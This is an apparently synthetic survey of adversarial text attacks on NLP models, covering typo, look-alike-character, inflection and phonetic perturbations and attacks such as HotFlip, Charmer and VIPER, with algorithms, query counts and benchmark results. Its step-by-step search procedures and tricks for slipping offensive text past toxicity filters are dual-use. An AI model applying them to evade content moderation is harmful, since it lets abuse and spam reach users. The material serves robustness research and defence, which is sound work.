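# Linguistic-Level Adversarial Attacks on NLP Models: Character, Morphological and Grammatical Perturbations

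## Adversarial text and the levels of language it can alter

In natural language processing (NLP), an adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a model errs although a person would still give the original answer. The alteration, which may be one change or several, is called a perturbation. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" changed a film-review classifier's rating from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

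Researchers first found adversarial examples in image recognition, where an attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small for anyone to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) explains that pixel values are continuous while letters and words are discrete, so even the smallest edit to a text is visible to a reader. An edit can also change what the text means. If an attacker reverses the sentiment of a review by deleting "not", a model that then changes its answer is correct.

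A definition for text therefore needs a substitute for invisibility. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, propose constraints on meaning, grammaticality, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. An attack on a model F alters an input x that F answers correctly, producing x_adv. It succeeds if a goal function G(F, x_adv) and every constraint C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv) return true. If x is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" violates the constraint on meaning, "Shall I compares thee" violates the one on grammaticality, and "Am I gonna compare thee" might make a reader suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the situation. The one on suspicion, for example, doesn't apply to people who share a pirated PDF, because they know that someone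 has altered it and don't mind. A change that preserves the meaning can also change the correct label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" and the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

Whether people would still give the original answer to an altered text has to be tested. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a word-replacement attack that worked well against classifiers. Human judges rated altered texts from one dataset and found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) used a more direct check, in which two annotators answered questions about the altered passages and a third settled disagreements. *perturber* (2026) reports a less labor-intensive method, in which a language model judged whether 313 pairs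 of texts had the same meaning. The paper also reports edit distance, the amount of surface change, because a verdict of "same meaning" is not very informative if the two texts are nearly identical. Using a model as the judge scales well, but it replaces the human judgment on which the definition of adversarial text depends.

### The levels

Researchers usually classify attacks by the size of the unit that the attacker edits. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) lists character, word, token and sentence. A linguistic classification instead uses the kind of structure that the edit disturbs. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, distinguish character, morphological, lexical, syntactic and semantic levels. Edits of the same size can fall at different linguistic levels. Replacing "scheduled" with "schedules" and replacing it with "planned"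 are both one-word edits, but the first keeps the lemma (the dictionary form, "schedule") and changes only the inflection (the word form that marks tense, number, person or degree), while the second brings in a different word.

Here is one question altered at each level:

| Level | "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" becomes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | When is the supsended team scheduled to retrun? | Neighbouring letters trade places |
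| Visual form | When is thë suspended teäm scheduled to retürn? | Look-alike characters replace plain letters |
| Sound | Wen is the suspended teem skeduled to return? | Spelling follows pronunciation |
| Inflection | When are the suspended team schedule to returned? | Lemmas stay, word forms change |
| Grammar | When the suspended team is scheduled to return? | The verb "is" stays behind its subject, a common learner's error |
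| Word choice | When is the suspended squad scheduled to return? | A synonym replaces "team" |
| Dialect | When the suspended team scheduled to return? | "Is" disappears, as African American Vernacular English allows |

The inflected version comes from a real attack by Tan and colleagues, in which a question-answering model changed its answer from the correct "2018" to "no answer". The other versions are invented examples that parallel it.

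The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, point out that swapping inflected forms in English mostly amounts to a spelling change, since the forms differ by a letter or two. The dialect version above differs from the original only in its grammar, and it is dialect rather than an error because a community of speakers drops the verb by rule. Eger and Benz distinguish more coarsely between low-level attacks, which often leave corrupt text that people can still decipher, and high-level attacks, which leave text that looks normal.

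### Models and scores

Nearly all the models in this literature from about 2019 onwards use a subword tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. A common word is often a single piece, but a misspelt version usually isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into several pieces and the model receives a different sequence than it would for the correct spelling. *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, gives this splitting as a possible reason why language models do worse on tasks such as counting or reordering letters than on syntax.

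Most of the older results come from models of the BERT type, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT is an encoder, meaning that it processes the whole text at once and produces an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each piece. It is also a masked language model, trained largely to predict hidden words from their context. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples of one task, and it scores each possible label or each possible answer span in a passage. RoBERTa and SpanBERT are variants with different training.

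A generative language model, the type behind today's chat systems, writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the pieces before it. It can do many tasks without task-specific training. This complicates testing because the wording of the instruction is part of the input. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) notes that evaluations of such models on dialect are sensitive to prompt design.

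The scores differ by task. Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model answers correctly. Question answering often uses F1, which gives partial credit. If P is the share of the model's answer that appears in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer that the model supplied, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For example, if a model answers "2018" when the correct answer is "June 2018", then P = 1 and R = ½, so F1 is about 0.67. The standard score for translation is BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words in the output with a human reference translation and penalises output that is too short. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

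Two further measures describe the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs, usually those that the model first answered correctly, on which its answer becomes wrong. Relative decrease is the loss of score divided by the score on clean text:

relative decrease = (clean score − score under attack) / clean score

Tan and colleagues tested SpanBERT on answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its F1 fell from 88.52 to 69.47, a relative decrease of 21.5%.

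For accuracy, the two measures are equal if the attacker perturbs only inputs that the model got right. If a model with 90% accuracy loses half its correct answers, its accuracy falls to 45% and both measures are 50%. They differ for F1 and BLEU because an answer can get worse without becoming completely wrong. Relative decrease also doesn't account for chance performance. A classifier choosing among three equally common labels would score about 33% by guessing, so if its accuracy falls from 90% to 33%, it is doing no better than chance, yet the relative decrease is only 63%.

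Recent tests of generative models often report measures other than attack success rate. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 language models, with up to about 235 billion parameters, and reports the absolute change in score after rewording by synonym or by syntax. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) counts changed responses. Character, word and sentence edits each changed more than 30% of GPT-4o's responses, while Gemini 2.0 Flash varied least among the models tested. A changed response may still be correct, so these percentages are not comparable with attack success rates.

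### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, an open-source Python library, on the view that an attack is a search problem. Each attack combines a goal, a way of generating candidates, a set of constraints and a search method. The 2020 release contained 16 published attacks rebuilt as "recipes" from these parts, including the inflection attack of Tan and colleagues, set up for machine translation.

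The recipe tries to drive BLEU down. TextAttack scores the model's translation of the altered sentence against the reference and declares success only when BLEU is zero or negligibly above it. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a translation that shares no run of four words with the reference scores practically zero in TextAttack's implementation, however well it reads. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* warns that single sentences can score very low even when they capture most of the meaning. The recipe can therefore record a success when the translation is still usable.

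The candidate set is the list of alternatives the attack may substitute at a given place. Here TextAttack considers only nouns, verbs and adjectives. It finds the word's lemma for the same part of speech, collects the lemma's inflected forms using the dictionary lookup described in LemmInflect's *The Inflection API*, and removes the original word. For "scheduled", this leaves "schedule", "schedules" and "scheduling".

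This step can fail unnoticed. According to a comment in the library's code, the labels from its part-of-speech tagger no longer matched those in the recipe's lookup table. Without a correction, the lookup returned no candidates for ordinary words and raised no error. The model under attack would then have appeared to resist inflectional changes, even though the attack had tried almost none.

Constraints then remove candidates or protect parts of the text. The recipe in TextAttack has two constraints. It may not change the same word twice, and it may not change stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Because the usual English stopword lists include "is", the recipe cannot change "is" to "are" in the question about the suspended team. A reimplementation can therefore search a narrower space than the published attack of the same name.

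The search method determines which candidates to try and which to keep. This recipe uses greedy search, which TextAttack implements as beam search with a width of one, meaning that it keeps one altered sentence at each step. It scores every permitted change at every position, keeps the most damaging result, and repeats the process on that sentence without revising earlier choices. The search ends when the goal is met or the candidates run out. Tan and colleagues' original program instead goes through the sentence word by word.

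Dividing an attack into parts matters most when comparing two attacks. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing attack recipes directly, because a higher success rate may come from a better search, better candidates or merely looser constraints. The constraints can have a larger effect than the other two. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on a well-known synonym attack to produce output that human judges found more acceptable, without changing its search, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

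### What the attacker must know

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters or gradients. The gradient shows how the model's loss, the measure of its error, responds to small changes in the input. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, give the usual estimate. If a substitution moves the numerical input from x to g(x), the loss l rises by roughly

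∂l/∂x · (g(x) − x)

The attacker can rank every candidate at once using the gradient from one backward pass through the model. The estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear near x and that the rest of the input stays fixed. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but the search usually finds a successful example anyway.

An attacker without access to the model's parameters can submit each candidate and observe the output. This is a query-based black-box attack, and the number of queries grows with the number of candidates. The inflection attack works this way. It needs at most the model's logits, the raw scores behind its answer, and for translation Tan and colleagues used only the output text. An English word usually has fewer than five inflected forms, so a sentence with five eligible words takes at most about two dozen queries in one pass.

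A blind attack perturbs text at random and never queries the model. Eger and Benz chose this setting for their benchmark. They fix a probability p and apply a misspelling or other character edit to about that share of the words in each text. They argue that this is the realistic case because someone who posts on social media has neither the model's training data nor unrestricted access to its predictions.

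An attack that queries the model can be much stronger than one that makes the same kind of edit at random. When Tan and colleagues picked inflections at random, SpanBERT's F1 fell from 88.52 to 84.88, a relative decrease of 4.1%. The version that queried the model caused a relative decrease of 21.5%, so most of the damage came from using the model's output to choose the edits.

### Evasion and inclusion

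Researchers study these attacks for two reasons that call for different evidence. One is deliberate evasion, in which someone who sends spam or posts abuse wants people to understand the message and a filter to miss it. Eger and Benz mention underscores inside words, phonetic respellings, and "Hilter" for "Hitler". An opponent will reuse whatever works, so whoever runs the filter has to care about the worst case, and an attack that searches for it is a reasonable test.

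The other reason is that models can fail on ordinary writing, with no attacker involved. Tan and colleagues note that two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language, and that many native speakers use a nonstandard dialect. Both groups often vary in their use of inflection. A model that fails on such writing serves these people worse than others, and the harm can be serious. Tan and colleagues cite the case of a man who was wrongly arrested in 2017 after a machine mistranslated his social media post.

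A worst-case search is a poor estimate of how much a model's performance drops for second-language speakers, because nobody writes by choosing the word forms that hurt a particular model most. Tan and colleagues concede that their method finds the target model's weaknesses rather than the errors of real learners, and that some of its sentences are unrealistic. The fall of 21.5% shows how far inflection alone can push SpanBERT, which would probably do better on questions typed by second-language speakers. Measuring the effect on these speakers requires text they wrote. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* uses artificial perturbations for training and natural dialect text for testing. The artificial changes altered tokenization in broadly the same way as dialect text, which is a reason to train on them, but texts that are tokenized similarly can still differ in grammar and vocabulary.

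## Character edits selected by a search

Misspellings can ruin a model's output even when nobody has chosen them with the model in mind. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, ran a blind attack on three systems that translate into English. Char2char processed the source text letter by letter, Nematus used subword pieces, and charCNN built an embedding for each word from its letters. The test sentences came from TED talks in French, German and Czech. There were four kinds of synthetic noise:

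- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, so "noise" becomes "nosie".
- Middle random shuffles every letter except the first and last ("nisoe").
- Fully random shuffles the whole word ("iones").
- Keyboard typo replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from Wikipedia revision histories and from texts by language learners. They then replaced every word for which the collection contained an error. These are the BLEU scores for German, leaving out the middle-random condition:

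| System | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

One wrong key in every word lowered Nematus's score by 98%. Natural errors appear less harmful, but they also affected fewer words, because the collection covered only about 40% of the words in the German test set.

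The evidence that people cope better is thin. It comes from one German speaker, who easily translated one scrambled passage that the systems could not (char2char's version repeated a phrase about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten"). But most words in that passage kept their first and last letters. Natural errors cut Google Translate's BLEU on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and running Google's spell-checker first raised it only to 25.0. On Czech, the spell-checker slightly lowered the score.

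Training on noise worked well for the kind of noise used in training. A charCNN trained on fully shuffled French words scored 39.73 on such text but 3.11 on keyboard typos, where the model trained on clean text scored 8.26. Training on a mixture of shuffled words, keyboard typos and natural errors gave scores between 31 and 37 on each of them, but lowered the score on clean text from 42.54 to 36.97. No model trained only on synthetic noise did well on natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and attributed 34% to pronunciation and 32% to omitted letters, and none of their four synthetic noise types imitates either. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports a better result on the same benchmark with a newer type of translation model. With synthetic noise only in the training data and natural errors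 only in the test data, training on noise helped significantly when the test text contained many misspellings. The earlier failure may therefore be due more to those particular noise types, or that model, than to synthetic noise in general.

These experiments corrupt a large share of the words in a text. An attacker who wants to leave the text nearly intact has to find the few edits that most affect the model's output.

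### HotFlip: using the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, find such edits with a white-box attack on models that take in text one character at a time. Such a model represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot per symbol in the alphabet, where the slot for the actual character holds 1 and all the others hold 0. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from slot a to slot b. If x_ij is the vector for the j-th character of the i-th word and J is the model's loss, the estimated rise in loss is

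∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a)

This is the linear estimate from the previous section, applied to a single letter. In its simplest form the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the derivative for every symbol at every position.
3. At each position, subtract the derivative for the current character from the derivative for each alternative.
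4. Apply the replacement with the largest difference anywhere in the text.
5. Compute a new gradient for the altered text and repeat.

The method treats an insertion as a chain of replacements, because every later letter in the word moves one place to the right. It treats a deletion the same way, with the later letters moving one place to the left. Longer chains would tend to be selected simply because they are longer, so the method divides the estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements in the chain.

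The steps above describe a greedy search. Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly use a beam search, which keeps ten altered texts at each step. It fooled their classifier more often than the greedy search did, especially when they counted only high-confidence errors. With beam width b and r edits, the beam search needs about br forward and backward passes. Measuring the exact effect of every replacement would need about brL|V| queries, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet.

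The test model sorted news items into four topics. The attack could change at most 10% of the characters and could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning. It fooled the model on more than 90% of items, even when only errors made with at least 90% confidence counted. When the confidence threshold was 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one item about Soweto's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. This seems to happen partly because a single edit can change the model's embedding of a word a lot. For example, the nearest neighbours of "loral", edited from "local", included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

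Ebrahimi and colleagues also built an attacker that had no access to gradients and queried the classifier with random character changes. The gradient attack was much more damaging, and its output was also more useful as training data for defending the classifier. HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of items without such training, on 95.63% after training on random changes, and on 69.32% after training on replacements chosen by the gradient.

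People mostly had no trouble with the altered texts. Crowd workers labelled 600 news items by topic, half of them altered, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones. This is much better evidence of readability than one translated passage, although readers can often guess a news topic from a few intact words.

HotFlip needs a derivative for each character, which a model with a subword tokenizer doesn't have, because its input is a sequence of pieces.

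### DeepWordBug and TextBugger: ranking the words first

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, avoid the gradient altogether. Their attack, DeepWordBug, first scores each word by its effect on the model's output F and then misspells the top-ranked words. They define several scores. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", these are:

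- Replace-1 is F for the whole sentence minus F for the sentence with an unknown word in place of "favorite".
- The temporal head score is F("This is definitely my favorite") minus F("This is definitely my").
- The temporal tail score is F("favorite restaurant") minus F("restaurant").
- The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where the attacker sets the weight λ.

The head and tail scores suit recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Replace-1 works with any classifier that returns a score, and needs one query per word plus one for the original text.

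The attack then makes one of four edits to each selected word. "Team" can become "Taem" (a swap), "Texm" (a substitution), "Tem" (a deletion) or "Tezam" (an insertion). Word-level models of that period had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. Misspelling "heart" as "herat" therefore replaced its embedding with the unknown one, and the choice of misspelling hardly mattered. On eight datasets, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level recurrent network and 48% for a character-level convolutional network. The character-level network's smaller drop fits this explanation, since it has no dictionary of words.

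*TextBugger* (2018) follows the same two stages and also has a white-box version. In the second stage, DeepWordBug makes a random typo in the chosen word, while TextBugger tries a sample of typos and keeps the best, according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024). *TextBugger* reports successful attacks on commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, for tasks including sentiment analysis and toxic content detection. Some texts altered to fool a model on the attacker's own machine also fooled the online services, so an attacker may need few or no queries to the real target. A user study found that the edits had little effect on human understanding.

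Both attacks assume that a typo does the most damage in the words that matter most to the prediction. That was nearly true when any misspelling produced an "unknown" word. With a subword tokenizer, the effect of a typo depends on the letter and its position, so a typo in a less important word may do more damage.

### Charmer: reducing the number of queries

Without a gradient, the sure way to find the most damaging edit is to try them all. A text of 50 characters has 51 places for an insertion, counting both ends, so an alphabet of 96 symbols allows 51 × 96 = 4,896 insertions. Replacing any character with one of the 95 other symbols gives 50 × 95 = 4,750 replacements, and there are 50 deletions, for a total of 9,696 single edits. The number of distinct texts is slightly lower, because some edits give the same result, such as deleting either "l" from "hello". There are roughly 9,696², or 94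 million, sequences of two edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues reduce this with an attack they call Charmer. It places an empty slot in every gap between characters and at both ends, so that a text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, and emptying a filled one is a deletion. For the 50-character text, one round has four steps:

1. Put a space at each of the 101 positions in turn, or delete the character there if it is already a space, and record the loss each time.
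2. Keep the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
3. Try all 96 symbols and the empty slot at each of these positions, which takes 20 × 97 = 1,940 queries.
4. Keep the text with the highest loss.

The loss is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the correct label, so the attack has succeeded once the loss rises above zero. If it hasn't, the next round starts from the altered text and tests all the positions again, since the first edit may have changed which ones matter. The search is greedy and limited to 10 edits, or 20 for the longer news texts.

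For the 50-character text, one round takes 2,041 queries, about a fifth of the full 9,696, and the saving grows with text length. With the same alphabet, the longest news text in the experiments, at 844 characters, would allow 162,144 single edits, and Charmer would need 3,629 queries, or about 2% of that number. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the best position and needs 198 queries for the 50-character text. Because Charmer selects positions by testing them with a space, it misses an edit if its position looked harmless in that test.

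The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of insertions, deletions and replacements in brackets. A swap counts as two of these.

| Attack | BERT, film reviews | BERT, news topics | Llama 2 7B, film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% (3.74) | 60.51% (11.75) | 50.82% (5.24) |
| TextBugger | 68.49% (5.97) | 50.85% (19.79) | 41.89% (8.99) |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% (1.74) | 95.86% (4.85) | 95.47% (2.55) |
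| Charmer | 100% (1.47) | 98.51% (3.68) | not run |

Charmer succeeds more often than rival attacks and makes far fewer edits. The rivals ran with their default settings, so their lower success rates may be partly due to stricter constraints rather than a weaker search. Stricter constraints are a less likely explanation for the difference in the number of edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how much the choice of position matters by limiting the attack to one edit and comparing Charmer's positions with the same number of random positions, using BERT on film reviews. Charmer's positions gave a much higher success rate for every number tested, from 1 to 70, but took about a quarter of a second longer on average. Both versions searched for the best symbol at each position, so a completely random typo would presumably do worse than either. The success rate rose only slowly beyond 20 positions,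 so Charmer uses 20.

A single Charmer edit fooled a normally trained BERT on 64% of the film-review sentences. Training on such edits lowered this to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean text from 92.4% to 87.2% and did not change the success rate of an attack that replaces whole words. Training on a word-replacement attack slightly raised the success rate of character edits, to 67%. Models appear to need separate training to resist each kind of attack.

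Charmer's outputs may not all be adversarial examples. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that character edits preserve meaning, measuring this by edit distance and the similarity of sentence embeddings. Neither measure would reliably detect a change from "not funny" to "now funny", a single edit that reverses the correct answer. HotFlip blocks this kind of change with a rule against producing known words, but Charmer's algorithm has no such rule.

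### Generative models

Charmer gets a classification from Llama 2 by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels as the next piece of text. Many commercial services return only the text of the answer, without these probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) uses the model's stated confidence instead, prompting it for an answer and a percentage, such as "A, 80%".

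One of their attacks adapts TextBugger. It removes each word in turn, records how far the model's stated confidence falls, and then alters the words whose removal lowered it most, partly by adding common typos. A second attack repeatedly tries random typos without ranking the words first. Both aim to lower the stated confidence, so any wrong answers are a side effect.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, random typos did more damage than the ranked attack. With the simplest prompt, the ranked attack overturned 15.9% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers, while random typos overturned 73.0%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 5.5% and 33.3%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for HotFlip and Charmer, because the two attacks ran for different numbers of iterations. On Llama, successful random attacks took an average of 22.8 iterations,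 compared with 5.1 for successful ranked attacks. An attack that tries many typos and checks the model's response is itself a search, even if it picks each typo at random.

The ranking may also have had little information to use, because Llama's confidence started at an average of 87% and seldom changed. The ranked attack lowered it on only 10.5% of the questions. Another prompt, which made the model state its confidence at each step of its reasoning, lowered Llama's starting average to 61%. The ranked attack then changed 30.8% of correct answers, and random typos changed 8.8%. The same reversal occurred on medical questions (53.2% against 17.4%) and on questions that need several steps of reasoning (36.8% against 9.7%). With this prompt, random typos still changed more of GPT-3.5's correct answers on TruthfulQA than the ranked attack did, so the explanation is at best partial.

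An attacker who can't query the target can search on a substitute model. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, train a small Polish classifier on the task as a proxy. They rank the words in an input with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the classifier's prediction. They then misspell up to ten of the top-ranked words, changing one to four letters in each, and give the altered text to larger models.

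On the small classifiers, misspelling the words ranked highest by SHAP succeeded more often than misspelling the same number of random words. Two simpler rankings based on gradients did about as well as random choice, so their scores give a rough baseline for measuring SHAP's advantage. With keyboard errors in one word, the Polish version of RoBERTa failed on 5.3% of inputs under the SHAP ranking and on 2.9% under a plain gradient ranking. With ten words, the rates were 24.9% and 13.5%. Choosing words by SHAP thus roughly doubled the success rate. This is a smaller gain than HotFlip's training experiment got from choosing edits by gradient, though the tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison.

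The three target models were not trained on the specific tasks. The table shows the success rate of keyboard errors, averaged over the number of words changed, with each model's accuracy on clean text in brackets.

| Task | Bielik 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair contract clauses | 28.5% (54%) | 7.6% (54%) | 33.3% (45%) |
| Ratings of online purchases | 19.6% (50%) | 17.5% (49%) | 34.6% (47%) |
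| Cyberbullying | 45.2% (65%) | 34.8% (82%) | 14.8% (87%) |
| Medical and hotel reviews | 30.2% (40%) | 2.8% (68%) | 5.1% (69%) |
| Product and university reviews | 43.2% (33%) | 7.5% (66%) | 13.7% (67%) |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the attacks surprisingly strong, but the accuracies in brackets weaken that conclusion. On the contract task, which has two possible answers, Llama was right less than half the time before any attack. On the cyberbullying task, a failed classifier that gave every message the same label reached 86.6%, so Mistral's 82% doesn't show that it could do the task. A model that is close to guessing will change many answers after any edit. On medical and hotel reviews, where Mistral and Llama clearly did better, keyboard errors succeeded on only 3% to 5% of inputs. Leaving out Polish diacritics, which is common in casual writing, succeeded against Mistral on less than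 3% of inputs in every task.

All the generative models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates don't carry over to current systems. The findings about what an attacker can do with each level of access will probably stay valid longer. An attacker can use a proxy model to pick out important words, but not to find which misspelling of a word will work against a particular target. Concentrating edits on important words can also make the key part of a text unintelligible to people, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues concede, and a wrong answer then no longer counts against the model. Random typos carry less of this risk because they spread the damage across the text.

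## Spelling, visual and phonetic attacks that people can read through

A random typo can make a word as hard for a person to read as for a model. Some blind attacks reduce this risk by using only changes that readers seem to cope with, such as look-alike letters, missing vowels and phonetic spellings. These attacks rely on differences between how people read and how models process text, so evidence about readers matters as much here as evidence about models.

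### VIPER and look-alike characters

People who write "!d10t" to get past a filter expect others to read it without trouble. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, automate this trick with an attack called VIPER, short for "visual perturber". VIPER goes through a text one character at a time. With probability p, it replaces the character with one of up to 20 visual neighbours. Three "character spaces" define what counts as a neighbour:

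- The image-based space draws each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters as a picture of 24 × 24 pixels and treats the 576 brightness values as a vector. Characters with similar vectors are neighbours, even if they are different letters, so "h" can become "b". Digits and punctuation can change too.
- The description-based space uses the official Unicode names. The neighbours of "a" are characters whose names also describe a small letter A, such as "à". Some look quite different from the original, such as the Cyrillic "и" for "i".
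- The easy space has one fixed substitute for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters. It is the same letter with a mark above or below it, such as "ĉ" for "c".

Six university employees and students with native or near-native English tried to recover the original sentences from altered ones. Eger and colleagues measured the edit distance between each answer and the original, which is roughly the share of characters the annotators got wrong. Even at p = 0.8, the annotators got at least 93% of the characters right in every space. In the easy space they reproduced 75% of the sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the sentences that VIPER had not altered. The score for unaltered sentences was below 100% because people also make mistakes when copying clean text.

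The image-based space was the hardest to read, partly because it alters numbers. A reader can often guess a damaged word from its context, but can't tell from a sentence about "3,080 workers" that the original figure was 3,000. With a character score of 93%, people probably recovered between 70% and 93% of the words. If errors were independent, a five-letter word would come out intact with probability 0.93⁵, or about 70%, but errors probably cluster in a few illegible words, which would leave more of the other words intact.

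The models did far worse. Eger and colleagues tested four tasks, mostly with networks that build word embeddings from characters, and report each score as a share of the clean score:

- Converting spelling to pronunciation suffered most. Replacing 10% of the characters cost 40% of the score.
- Three part-of-speech taggers all fell below 60% of their clean scores at p = 0.4.
- Chunking, which groups words into phrases, fell further than tagging. The largest loss on any task was 82%.
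- Toxic comment detection lost 30% only at p = 0.9.

The toxicity result looks better than it is because it is measured in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, so if the clean score is close to 1, a loss of 30% is more than half of the drop to random guessing.

The losses were almost identical in the easy and description-based spaces, although people found the easy one much easier to read. This is probably because the learned character embeddings contain almost no visual information. In one model, the nearest neighbours of "A" were mostly Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Such a model is unlikely to treat "Â" as closer to "A" than any other rare symbol is.

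VIPER makes many of its edits to words that hardly affect the result. At p = 0.1, it lowered the predicted toxicity of 24.1% of toxic comments, and in 55% of these cases it had altered a word from a hand-made list of 20 offensive terms. A lower toxicity score doesn't necessarily change the model's decision, so the 24.1% can't be compared with an attack success rate.

Eger and colleagues tried three defences. Adversarial training replaced characters in the training text with probability 0.2. Visual embeddings gave the model the 576 pixel values of each character instead of a learned vector. Rule-based recovery replaced every non-standard character with its nearest standard one in the image-based space before the model processed the text.

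Against the description-based attack at p = 0.5, adversarial training recovered 17 percentage points of the clean score for chunking and 12 for tagging. Visual embeddings alone helped greatly with pronunciation but slightly lowered tagging and chunking scores. Combining them with adversarial training raised the gain for tagging to about 20 points, but chunking stayed below 60% of its clean score at p = 0.9. Training on random character replacements also helped, though less than training on visual ones, so part of the benefit seems to come from training on damaged text of any kind.

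Rule-based recovery undid the easy attack almost completely, and with a better lookup table it also works against the description-based attack. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) ran VIPER against five detectors, including two based on BERT and Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Averaged over two spaces and two values of p, VIPER lowered the detection rate for offensive tweets by 37 percentage points. Rusert and colleagues then looked up each non-standard character's official name and substituted the letter given there, which cut the average loss to 7 points.

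Some of those 7 points may not be due to VIPER. In the easy space, each detector's change in score after the clean-up was identical at p = 0.1 and p = 0.4. One lost 18 points at both levels, and another gained 7. The clean-up had probably removed the attack entirely, leaving only its own side effects. It works so well because it reverses the table from which VIPER draws its substitutes. It would not repair "!d10t" because it leaves standard punctuation and digits unchanged.

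### Zéroe: ten attacks and the abilities behind them

Eger and Benz extend the idea from look-alike characters to a catalogue of character-level attacks called Zéroe. The program draws the words of a text in random order and alters each with probability p, stopping when it has altered a share p of the words or has none left to draw. Because it can fall short of that share but never exceed it, it alters slightly fewer words on average than p suggests. With 20 words and p = 0.5, the average is about 9 instead of 10.

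Some attacks use a second probability, φ, to control how much of a selected word they change. Eger and Benz set φ equal to p. The examples below are invented.

| Attack | "suspended" becomes | Rule | Human ability or habit cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner shuffle | snedsuepd | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | People understand words whose outer letters stay in place |
| Full shuffle | pdsenedus | Shuffle all letters | None |
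| Intruders | su\*spen\*ded | Insert one symbol, possibly several times, with probability φ at each gap | Unobtrusive symbols may hardly disturb readers, and people use them to avoid censorship |
| Disemvowelling | sspndd | Remove a, e, i, o and u from words of four or more letters | Text messages often omit vowels |
| Truncation | suspende | Remove the last letter | People can predict a word's ending from its beginning |
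| Segmentation | suspendedteam | Join neighbouring words | People learn in infancy to find word boundaries |
| Keyboard typos | suspemded | Replace letters with neighbours on the keyboard | People make such slips when typing |
| Natural typos | suspened | Substitute a recorded human error from Belinkov and Bisk's lists | People make these errors |
| Phonetic | suhspended | Respell the word by its sound | People respell words by mistake and for fun |
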